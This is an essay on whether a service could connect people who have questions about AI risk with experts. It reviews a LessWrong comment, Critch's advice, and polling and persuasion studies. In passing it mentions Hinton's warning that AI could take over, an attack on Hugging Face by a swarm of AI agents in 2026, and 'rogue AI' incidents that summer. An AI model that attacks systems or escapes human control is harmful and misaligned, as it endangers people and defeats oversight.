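# Connecting people who have questions about AI risk with experts who can answer them

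## People with questions about AI risk and people with answers

In April 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). He gave interviews the following month, and his warnings reached many people who knew little about the subject. On 3 May the rapper Snoop Dogg brought them up on stage in Beverly Hills, at the Global Conference of the Milken Institute, an economic think tank. The institute had advertised the session, *A Conversation with Snoop Dogg and Larry Jackson* (2023), as half an hour on hip-hop culture, business and leadership. Snoop Dogg said he had heard "the old dude that created AI" call it unsafe, and asked whether we were in a movie. According to Business Today's *Are we in a movie right now?* (2023), he also wondered whether he should invest in AI so that he could have one with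 him, asked the audience if they knew, and said that he was lost.

Snoop Dogg did not name the man he had heard. Pringle (2023) wrote in *Snoop Dogg goes off script in interview with former Apple Music director* that the man may have been Hinton. Later that month, Bobby Allyn of the American broadcaster NPR reported that it was Hinton, who told Allyn that the clip had made him laugh.

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues that things smarter than people can outsmart them and cause them trouble. Many writers mean only harm on the scale of human extinction, which they call existential risk or x-risk. In *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), Critch defines preventing such harm as an extreme special case of AI safety, the wider work of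 getting AI systems to avoid risks. Hinton warned about harms across this whole range. He told Allyn that AI systems could become more intelligent than people and decide to take over, and Allyn reported that he was also thinking of disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections.

Hinton was 75 at the time, a British academic living in Toronto who had researched AI for fifty years. In 2012 he and two of his students built a neural network, a program that learns from many examples, such as photographs, how to tell a flower from a dog. Allyn describes that work as the foundation of many later tools, including ChatGPT. Hinton had long thought that an AI with greater general intelligence than a person was 30 to 50 years away, but by May 2023 he thought it might be only five.

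### The argument for a clearinghouse

Within days of the conference, the user Vaniver took the scene as an example of a general problem in a comment on LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed AI risk for many years. The comment is in his shortform, a page where a user collects brief notes. He must have posted it between 3 May 2023, the day of the conference, and 8 May, when Steven K replied. Vaniver called it a matching problem: some people have questions about AI safety, others have answers, and somebody should bring them together. Below, an asker is anyone with a question about AI risk, whether a member of the public, a journalist, a podcaster or a lawmaker. The argument has five premises.

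1. People usually adopt the view of a local authority, meaning a person or body they already trust on a subject. Vaniver's example is face masks. Someone who regards the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as the authority takes its position, and someone who regards a mothers' group on Facebook as the authority takes the group's.
2. On AI risk most people have no local authority. Vaniver thinks that for many of them films are about the only familiar source with any opinion on AI, and that this is why Snoop Dogg asked about a movie.
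3. Leading experts, the few researchers whom the public and the press ask for by name, cannot take thousands of requests. They will record a podcast or write a blog post that reaches many people at once, and they will talk privately with people who interest them. Otherwise they are busy or unwilling.
4. Tens of other people, perhaps hundreds, know enough to take those requests. The standard here is that of a good-enough expert, someone whose answer would be better than that of whoever the asker would otherwise consult.
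5. Askers and good-enough experts cannot easily find each other. Vaniver implies this more than he argues for it, by asking whether a meeting place already exists and whether anyone is trying to build one.

From these premises he concludes that both sides would gain from a clearinghouse, a service that receives questions and connects each with a suitable person. He compares this to calculus, which some people would pay to learn and others would teach for money, so introducing them leaves both better off. His wording is loose enough to also cover a directory, a published list of experts from which the asker chooses one to contact. The following sections examine the premises in order and then describe what people have built.

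The comment is a few paragraphs long and gives no data. Its figures are guesses, but they show how much each expert's workload depends on the number of good-enough experts. If ten thousand people each want half an hour, ten leading experts would have to give 500 hours each, or about twelve working weeks. If a clearinghouse could draw on a roster of a hundred good-enough experts, each would have to give 50 hours. Vaniver leaves open whether a hundred such people exist and whether they have enough free hours to answer the requests.

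The conclusion also depends on the unstated premises that good-enough experts are willing as well as able to answer, and that askers will believe them. Both conditions are easier to meet in calculus, where the tutor is paid and the student soon finds out, in an examination or at work, whether the lessons were any good. Someone who asks whether AI could cause human extinction has no comparable check on the answer. Vaniver also openly describes the lack of a local authority as an opportunity for people like himself, who have thought a great deal about AI risk, to take that role. This gives a doubtful asker a reason to wonder who chose the expert.

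People who replied to the comment named some partial versions of the idea, including AISafety.info's written answers and planned chatbot, LessWrong's monthly open question threads, and a group called AI Safety Quest.

Vaniver's term "interview requests" fits some askers better than others. A member of the public may want a private conversation, while a journalist wants a quote before a deadline and a podcaster wants an hour of talk. The good-enough standard is easy to defend for a private conversation, where a mistake misleads one person, but harder to defend for a podcast, where the guest addresses the whole audience. Vaniver explicitly contrasts the standard with the case of someone "speaking to the whole world". A lawmaker's question poses the same problem if the answer ends up in a bill.

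Some people ask questions so that they can answer other people's. In *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [April 2023]* (2023), one of the monthly threads, a reader who often wanted to persuade people that AI safety mattered asked how to do it in one minute, before they lost interest. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a person's mind can do.) Others want to ask anonymously. The thread's organisers wrote that beginners' questions can be intimidating to ask, and offered an anonymous form. Steven K passed on at least seven anonymous questions. A clearinghouse that introduces two people to each other would also need a way to serve people who don't want to be identified.

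### Critch and the fire department

Critch, an expert who receives such requests, describes the same gap in *Who to contact about x-risk*, a post on his website. During a year of serious wildfires near his home, he called the local fire department a few times when he was worried. Someone kindly answered his questions and told him how to sign up for regular updates, and he later received the department's test messages. He writes that people who are worried about existential risk have no equivalent number to call. Many of them contact him because it is his field, and he feels bad that he lacks the time to answer them well. The post is undated, but he presumably wrote it before April 2024, because it lists the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed that month, as a place to contact.

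This is first-hand support, though from one person, for two of Vaniver's premises, that askers lack a recognised authority and that well-known researchers cannot keep up. The comparison with fires slightly overstates the case for a hotline. A fire department can find out where a fire is and tell the caller whether to leave the house. Nobody can locate AI risk in that way, and Critch himself says that the world has no recognised best source of information about it.

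He suggests three kinds of people to contact in the meantime. Therapists can help someone whose worry about existential risk interferes with sleep, food, family, friends or work, or who wants to manage the anxiety better. He advises trying three to five and staying with the best, and looking for one with a PhD if the others find the subject too abstract. He wants people to do this before they approach experts, because he expects a conversation with a frightened person to be unproductive.

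For expert information, he suggests academics. Besides the Oxford institute, he names the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, but he warns that their staff are extremely busy and will probably not have time for most people. The asker should then try the nearest university and, if that fails too, municipal or state government representatives, who can supply basic information or stand in for experts. These representatives will know less than the asker would like, so the asker should ask them to find out more and report back. An official may have better luck than a private citizen in getting to talk to an expert.

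Critch knows that the university and the town council will often have no good answer, but he recommends asking them anyway because each request is evidence of demand. Enough requests to universities could eventually create jobs for people who want to think and communicate about existential risk for a living. He argues that governments mostly attend to what people press them about: "If we never ask, our governments will never learn to answer." Some of his acquaintances object that government interest would politicise the subject and damage discussion of it. He grants that this is partly true but considers it a secondary effect, and thinks gradual pressure on local representatives does more good than harm.

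Vaniver would build a service to connect askers with people who can already answer, while Critch would have askers keep taking questions to their existing institutions until those institutions learn to answer them. This would develop local authorities where there are none. Critch's plan needs no new organisation or list of approved experts, but it is slow, and people who ask early may spend time on a call and get nothing from it. He gives no example of a university hiring someone because callers kept asking about existential risk.

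### Four kinds of question

People with questions about AI risk need different kinds of help, so a therapist will be useful to some and an academic to others. Their questions fall roughly into four kinds: what is known, what experts believe, what should be done, and how to live with the worry. People asked all four kinds in the open threads of 2023, but those who post on such forums are already more interested in the subject than most of Hinton's audience, so the threads cannot show how common each kind is among the public.

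Some questions are about things that are already known. One of the anonymous askers wanted to know how programmers can build something whose inner workings they do not understand, and whether they are closer to breeders than to car designers. Another asked, in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* (May 2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, when people began to use the term "AI alignment", which means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. Anyone with a grounding in machine learning can explain the first, and anyone who has followed the field can look up the second. The answers are the same whoever asks, so one good explanation can serve thousands of readers.

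Questions about what experts believe need a different kind of person to answer them. A participant in the May thread could read one article and conclude that everyone was going to die, then read another and conclude that all was well, and lacked the expertise to judge between them. They wanted to know where the two camps disagree and why. A researcher convinced of either view may explain that disagreement poorly, even if they are good at research. The asker needs someone who knows both literatures and can report them fairly.

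Sometimes a question can be answered by someone who remembers the right source. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI risk, had argued that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and the village idiot. A reader in the April thread took this to imply that an AI on Einstein's level would follow GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, within about a year. The reader found that unlikely and asked whether Yudkowsky had ever acknowledged a mistake. Several people replied at length with their own thoughts on chess programs and language models. Steven K satisfied the reader by quoting a podcast in which Yudkowsky says that GPT-4 was staying near the human level for longer than he had pictured.

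Technical knowledge is less useful for answering questions about what should be done. Hinton refused to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI research because, he told Allyn, the research would then happen in China. That is a judgement about how states compete, and fifty years of work on neural networks do little to qualify him to make it. Allyn reports that even Hinton has no answers on how exactly governments should regulate AI. A lawmaker with that question would do better to ask someone who works on policy.

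Some people who ask what should be done want to know what they themselves should do, and the answer depends on the person. A computer technician asked how to plan a career now that software could write code. He said he was not a hard worker and thought he was only a little above average in intelligence. A student finishing a master's degree in computer science asked whether to take a paid online course in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for success) before moving into AI safety. A careers adviser or teacher who asks them a few questions could help either of them more than a famous scientist who has only five minutes to talk.

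Other people want to know how to live with the worry, and more information may not help them. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, describes a common sequence in which people first meet the idea with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and often feel fear only after thinking about it for a long time. This is the campaigners' impression and not a measurement, but at least one account fits it. In 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote of feeling AI risk "in my bones" for the first time. This person had read Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022 and found them intellectually convincing, so a second explanation would have been of little use. For someone in this position, Critch's advice to see a therapist makes sense, and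 the therapist need not know much about AI.

People often ask several of these questions at once. In a few sentences, Snoop Dogg asked whether the danger was real, whether he should invest, and whether anybody in the room understood what was going on. A clearinghouse has to work out which question matters most to him before it can choose someone to answer it. With a directory, he has to work that out himself. The asker's outlook can matter as much as the topic. One participant in the May thread asked whether the concepts of AI safety make sense only to atheists who think the mind is a kind of computation. The participant pointed out that some Christians expect prophecies about a New Earth to come true, which would rule out the extinction of all human life. A machine-learning researcher could explain to such a person how neural networks learn, but might have nothing useful to say about the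 prophecies.

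## How people form views when no one they trust has a position

In early 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told healthy Americans that they did not need face masks. In April it advised them to cover their faces in public. People who trusted the agency could change their minds when its advice changed, without learning how a virus travels through the air. Those who trusted a mothers' group could wait to hear from the other mothers. Vaniver's first two premises are that people usually form their views by following someone they trust, and that they have nobody to follow on AI risk.

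### Deference to people nearby

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential election of 1940. They found that newspapers and radio changed few votes. Voters who changed their minds, or made them up late, were more likely to mention a conversation with someone who had been following the campaign. Lazarsfeld concluded that ideas often pass from the media to opinion leaders, who pay attention to a subject, and then to people they know. He and Elihu Katz tested this two-step flow in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Asked who had influenced them on groceries, fashion, films and public affairs, the women mostly named people much like themselves, and different people for different subjects. Opinion leaders on films were often young and single, and those on groceries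 often had large families.

Snoop Dogg's question fits this account. He had heard Hinton's warning through the media but had nobody for the second step, so he asked a room full of strangers.

The Decatur interviews also suggest why people may have no one to ask about a new subject. If they go to different people for different subjects, somebody in their circle has to become interested in AI first, whereas one person trusted on everything would only need to form an opinion on it. The reader in the April 2023 thread who wanted to explain AI safety in one minute was trying to become the person friends could ask about AI. If a clearinghouse helped such readers, its answers, including any mistakes, would also reach their friends.

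*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, uses the same research to explain why arguments about extinction have had little public effect. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that many people "believe what their friends believe". On this view, a casual remark from a friend may persuade someone more than a sound argument from a stranger.

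Deference can still be reasonable, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be more rational than working a question out for oneself. If a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, he argued, then the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if they do not know the expert's reasons and could not follow them. Nobody, including scientists, could learn much by believing only what they could check themselves. Hardwig's example is a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

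The layperson still needs good reasons to think that the expert is one. Someone who follows the CDC can point to its staff and its long record with infectious diseases. Following the mothers' group is justified only if one of the mothers has looked at the evidence, or is herself following someone who has. On AI risk, the chain may not lead to anyone who has looked at the evidence, as when a person repeats the opinion of a friend who was thinking of a film. It may also lead to one of several experts who disagree, and the layperson then has to choose between them, which is harder than finding one.

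### What people use instead

Vaniver guessed that people in this position draw on films, and there is some evidence for this. Eileen Yam directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In September 2025 she told the podcast host Robert Wiblin about a survey that asked people to describe the main risks of AI to society in their own words. She said that a "notable share" mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but gave no percentage. She could not remember a feature film about a sinister smartphone, and thought that culture had prepared people to fear AI but not earlier inventions.

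Films seem to have shaped what people think AI is, as well as whether they fear it. In a UK survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, published in 2019 and summarised in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about half the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. ChatGPT appeared three years later, so the figures would probably be different now. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the dominant stories come from science fiction and Hollywood and distract people from what the technology can do. One of them had a similar complaint about serious books on the dangers of AI by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, saying that their wonderful stories make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

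According to the summary of Yam's interview, the biggest concerns in Pew's surveys were about damage to people's abilities and relationships rather than science-fiction catastrophes. Vaniver's guess therefore goes too far if it means that most people's worries come from films. One schoolteacher wrote that AI was slowly taking over children's curiosity, problem-solving and creativity, a view that presumably came from the classroom. People with no authority to follow can still draw on their own work and families, although they can learn little from that experience about whether an AI system could escape human control.

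Company leaders are another source of views. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Study Report*, Travis M.'s account of an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, offers tentative evidence that such leaders influence what people worry about. Participants rated their concern about sixteen possible problems with AI. They worried most about misinformation, then scams, then authoritarian control, and least, by a clear margin, about the possibility that AI systems might suffer. Travis M. suggests this may be partly because AI executives often talk in public about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, while nobody so prominent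 tells the public to take AI suffering seriously. He also suggests that people may not care whether machines suffer, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Unlike a film or a signed statement, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions. Yam told Wiblin that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, twice the share in 2023, and experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's minds. But in Pew's surveys, 73% said that AI should play no role in advising people about faith in God, and 36% said the same about support for mental health. Someone whose question about AI risk is partly religious, like the participant in the May thread who raised the prophecies about a New Earth, may want a person to answer it.

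There is also evidence that people want to know more about AI. When Pew asked Americans whether people were making too much of AI, 21% said yes, 36% said people were describing it about right, and 36% said people were making too little of it. Nearly three-quarters thought it important for people to learn what AI is. Few of them are likely to look for an expert on extinction risk, but the figures do not suggest that the public is tired of the subject.

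### Whom people trust on AI

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared the views of the American public with those of people who work on AI. In August 2024 they surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and weighted the answers to match the population. To survey experts, they compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and received 1,013 responses between August and October. They did not weight the experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures on who works in AI, so those results describe only the experts who replied.

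| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a very or somewhat positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited about it | 51% | 15% |
| Increased use of AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
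| Not confident that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

If most Americans treated AI experts as the authority on AI, one would expect the two columns to be closer. Either the experts' views are not reaching the public or the public hears them and does not adopt them. There are reasonable grounds for the second. Many of the experts earn their living from AI, and a truck driver who hears that they expect to benefit from it may conclude that they are right about themselves and wrong about truck drivers. (In fact 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, against 33% of the public.)

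Pew counted as an "AI expert" anyone who presented at one of these conferences, which covered business, ethics and social science as well as technical research. If Vaniver's clearinghouse recruited from the same conferences, it would often introduce a worried person to an optimist. The answer would also depend on which expert the person met. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

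Most questions about trust in AI are about whether people trust someone to control it, not whether they trust someone to explain it. A person could think that the government will regulate AI badly and still believe a government scientist who describes the danger. The same goes for companies. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. People in the first group might reasonably discount an executive's defence of the company's products, but they might take a warning from the same executive more seriously, since it seems to go against the company's interests.

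The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, came closer to asking whom people would believe. Participants in its first study, in December 2022, generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. They preferred to learn more about the danger from scholarly articles, though it is doubtful that many would have read one.

As of late 2025, political parties did not seem to be filling this role either. On many subjects, Americans can adopt the view of the party they support, and the two sides' opinions then diverge. But Travis M. found that neither political leaning nor how much people said they knew about AI predicted their overall concern. In Pew's survey, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. These results fit Vaniver's picture of unclaimed territory, but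 they could also mean that people have heard from both parties and found that they agree.

### Whether hearing about the danger changes views

If people have no settled view when no one they trust has a position, a single article or talk should be able to change what they think. Researchers have tested this several times, mostly by asking people the same questions before and after they read or heard one.

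The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a December 2022 study in which Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. She ran ten surveys of 50 people, each using one news article or video about AI and human extinction. Before and after reading or watching it, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years, in order of probability. She counted a participant's awareness as increased if AI appeared only on the second list or ranked higher there than on the first. Awareness increased in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

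These are large changes for a few minutes of reading or watching, but the study's design makes them look larger than they are. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will easily think of AI when asked what might cause extinction, whether or not the video convinced them. The study had no control group to show how many people change their lists simply because they answer twice. The 40% figure also counts movement towards AI without subtracting movement away from it. A reader of the summary warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated. Georgiadis did not test how long the effect lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

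The Existential Risk Observatory ran a second study in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven articles and videos. It bears more directly on deference because participants also said whether they trusted the outlet. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that awareness increased in 52% of participants for the item from *The Economist*, 48% for those from CNBC and CNN and for Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, and about 30% for the two from Fox News. More than 80% had some trust in each of the first four outlets, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. The Observatory took this as a sign that trusted sources have more effect.

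That may be right, but each outlet ran a different piece, so a better argument could also explain a bigger effect. A proper test would show the same text under different outlets' names. The groups were also small. In a group of 50, 52% is 26 people and 30% is 15. The results were less clear on other measures. The Fox News video raised the average estimate of extinction risk by about 8 percentage points, roughly as much as *The Economist* did, while a second article in *Time* raised it by only about 4. Readers of the first study disagreed in a similar way about a CNN item featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking and the writer James Barrat. One thought it worked so well because of Hawking's reputation as a genius, and another credited Barrat's smooth delivery.

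Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a stronger design. In 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, also from Prolific, and randomly assigned them to groups. One group saw five headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

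The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points but was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They do not report asking participants again later. With a control group, then, the effect is still there but modest, at least for headlines. Whichever headlines they had seen, people still thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones.

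An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 was closer to talking to an expert than reading headlines is. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments and common questions to him for 35 minutes, after which the audience asked their own. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, out of about 180, who completed a survey both before and after the event.

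The survey asked what probability they put on AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. More than half the participants did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Those who had known least beforehand changed the most:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
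|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and half the survey's authors had just been on stage trying to convince them. Some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The pattern in the table is harder to dismiss because all the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not move more just because they had started lower. The pattern also fits the idea that people without a settled view adopt that of the first informed person they hear.

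This is both useful and risky for a clearinghouse. The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Yet they had heard only one expert, whose views are far from typical. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The survey question did not include the assumption that development would go unimpeded, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. If the first good-enough expert people meet has this much influence, the choice of expert matters most for the askers who are least able to judge it.

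People who already know the field are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read short texts on AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) The experts liked the texts, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and afterwards were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the change was so small that it may have been due to chance.

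### Awareness without action

Knowledge of the danger has spread since Vaniver wrote. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list three possible causes of human extinction, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. Its post *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, after the summer of 2026. The post suggests that faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents with rogue AI systems may explain the last rise. With 300 people in a survey, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. But the respondents come from Prolific, whose users are not a random sample of Americans, so the title overstates the result, and the post itself says that the 34% means little on its own.

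People can name a danger without having a view on it, let alone acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that prominent warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public. They cite polls in which concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60%, and surveys in which people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

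The paper gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so do not see how quickly AI could improve, and they respond weakly to dangers unconnected to their own lives. According to the paper, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, was one of the films that did move the public, because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The paper also suggests that people who already work on AI safety are unusually able to think about extinction without turning away. If so, they may be poor judges of what would persuade other people.

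Trippenbach and colleagues then wrote eighteen short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

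This method ranks messages against each other, so it shows that messages about jobs are more compelling than messages about extinction, but not whether messages about extinction have any effect on their own. The search figures have a similar weakness, since nobody knows how many people would have searched without the warnings. Staff at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper, and they want to find messages that make people act. That gives them an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to prefer one theme over another. Their ranking also agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms.

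The argument is a stronger objection to advertising campaigns, which have to interest people who have not asked anything, than to a clearinghouse, which serves people who already have a question. The results suggest that many of those questions will be about jobs and children. A roster only of people who can explain how AI might end humanity would be of little help to a worried parent.

The warnings may also have had a slow effect that was not yet visible in 2025, when the paper was written. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that people who are aware of the danger often support strict measures, such as a government-ordered pause, and that some who are unaware of it do too. But in December 2025 he thought that regulation aimed specifically at extinction was unlikely to have majority support.

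### Possible authorities in late 2026

Vaniver's remark that films were almost the only familiar source with an opinion on AI was roughly true in early May 2023, but several institutions have since taken positions. The statement on extinction appeared at the end of May. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

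The closest equivalent to a CDC for AI risk is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts write under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the support of some thirty governments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some consider it likely, and others think it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. This is useful to someone who asks what experts believe, but less useful to someone who wants to adopt an authority's position, as people did with masks, because the report doesn't settle the disagreement or make policy recommendations.

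The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test new AI models for dangerous abilities and write mostly for governments and AI companies. Many people who would benefit from their work have presumably never heard of the institute.

Church and union members already know these institutions and often trust them. In its January 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican relayed some researchers' concern that AI weapons could pose an "existential risk" to entire regions or even to humanity. A Catholic who reads it has a position from an authority on moral questions, though the Vatican relied on the researchers for the technical claim. Unions have mostly dealt with AI at work. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won limits on how studios may use it. A screenwriter who worries about losing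 work can therefore turn to an organization that is both familiar and knowledgeable about the issue, but may have no such authority on the risk of extinction.

The lack of a position is therefore no longer the main obstacle. It is uncertain whether people trust any of these bodies on AI risk, and trust does not automatically carry over from one subject to another. The women of Decatur, for example, named different advisers for groceries and public affairs. None of the surveys described above measured whether people would believe a bishop, a union official or a member of parliament who told them that AI was dangerous, and Pew's figures on regulation give little reason to think they would trust politicians. So Vaniver's second premise now holds only in a weaker form: most people can find an authority with a view on AI risk, but there is little evidence that they have accepted one.

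Local politicians may have an advantage here, because people can ask them directly. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI. The broadcaster KSAT reported that people from the AI industry voiced alarm there. This is close to what Critch had in mind when he told worried people to contact their municipal representatives. A New Yorker who calls a council member about AI may now reach someone who has at least heard experts talk about it.

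## Why leading experts cannot answer everyone

Someone who hears a warning about AI on the news could try asking the person who gave it. Vaniver's third premise is that this rarely works, because leading experts cannot talk to everyone. For example, in the same week as Snoop Dogg's question, Hinton said that he had received a request to talk every two minutes since he announced his resignation from Google, according to Fortune (2023), which drew on an interview in the *Guardian*.

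Taken literally, that is 30 requests an hour, or 1,200 in a forty-hour working week. Declining each one would have taken Hinton half of every working day, even at one minute per request. At this rate, Vaniver's "ten thousand interview requests", which reads like a figure of speech, would arrive in just over eight working weeks. But Hinton was probably giving an impression rather than a count, and he gave it within days of resigning, when interest in him was unusually high. It is unclear how long the rush lasted.

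Other accounts contain no numbers. Critch says only that he lacks the time to answer people well. Bengio's website directs journalists to the press address of Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montreal, and lists a senior assistant who runs his office's operations, so he presumably gets more requests than he could sort through alone. Neither he nor Stuart Russell appears to have published how many requests he receives or turns down. The case that leading experts are overloaded therefore depends mostly on arithmetic.

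### Broadcasting and conversation

An expert's bandwidth is the hours they can give to questions, compared with the hours that the requests would take. One hour spent on a radio interview, a podcast or a blog post can serve any number of people, while private conversations take another hour for each asker. Allyn (2023) interviewed Hinton once for *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, and public radio stations in Colorado, Kentucky and Alaska all put the interview on their websites without any extra work from Hinton.

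Suppose that ten thousand people each want an hour of an expert's time, including scheduling and preparation. An expert who sets aside five hours a week for 48 weeks a year has 240 hours, and would need about 42 years to talk to them all. Two hundred people sharing the work would need 50 hours each, or ten weeks at the same pace. One expert would take too long even if these guesses are far too high. A thousand people wanting half an hour each would still take about two years.

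Broadcasting cannot do all of this work, because listeners cannot interrupt a radio programme to say that they are lost or that they are really worried about their job. A broadcast can also increase the demand for conversations. Snoop Dogg, for example, had questions because he had already heard Hinton. If a million people hear an interview and one in ten thousand writes to the expert, the expert has 100 new requests. Answering them at an hour each, for five hours a week, would take 20 weeks.

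### Why demand gathers on a few names

Ten thousand requests would be manageable if askers spread them evenly over a few hundred people. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why they might not in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), which is about how small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in income. *Perfectly competitive superstars*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes his two conditions.

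Rosen's model depends on two conditions. The first is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Rosen wrote that a series of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". The second is a technology that lets very few sellers serve the whole market. Before the phonograph, the best singer in town might be the best that people there would ever hear, but afterwards they could buy a recording of the tenor Enrico Caruso. The economist Felix Koenig later found the same pattern in mid-twentieth-century American television. According to the American Economic Association, the spread of television raised the pay of top entertainers at the expense of those at the bottom, and Koenig's study was among the first to confirm Rosen's model with data.

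Podcasts and television let one expert reach a mass audience, as the phonograph did for the singer Enrico Caruso. Suppose people would rate an hour with a leading expert at 10 and an hour with a good-enough expert at 9. Both programmes take an hour, so everyone chooses the leading expert, and the other has no audience despite being nearly as good.

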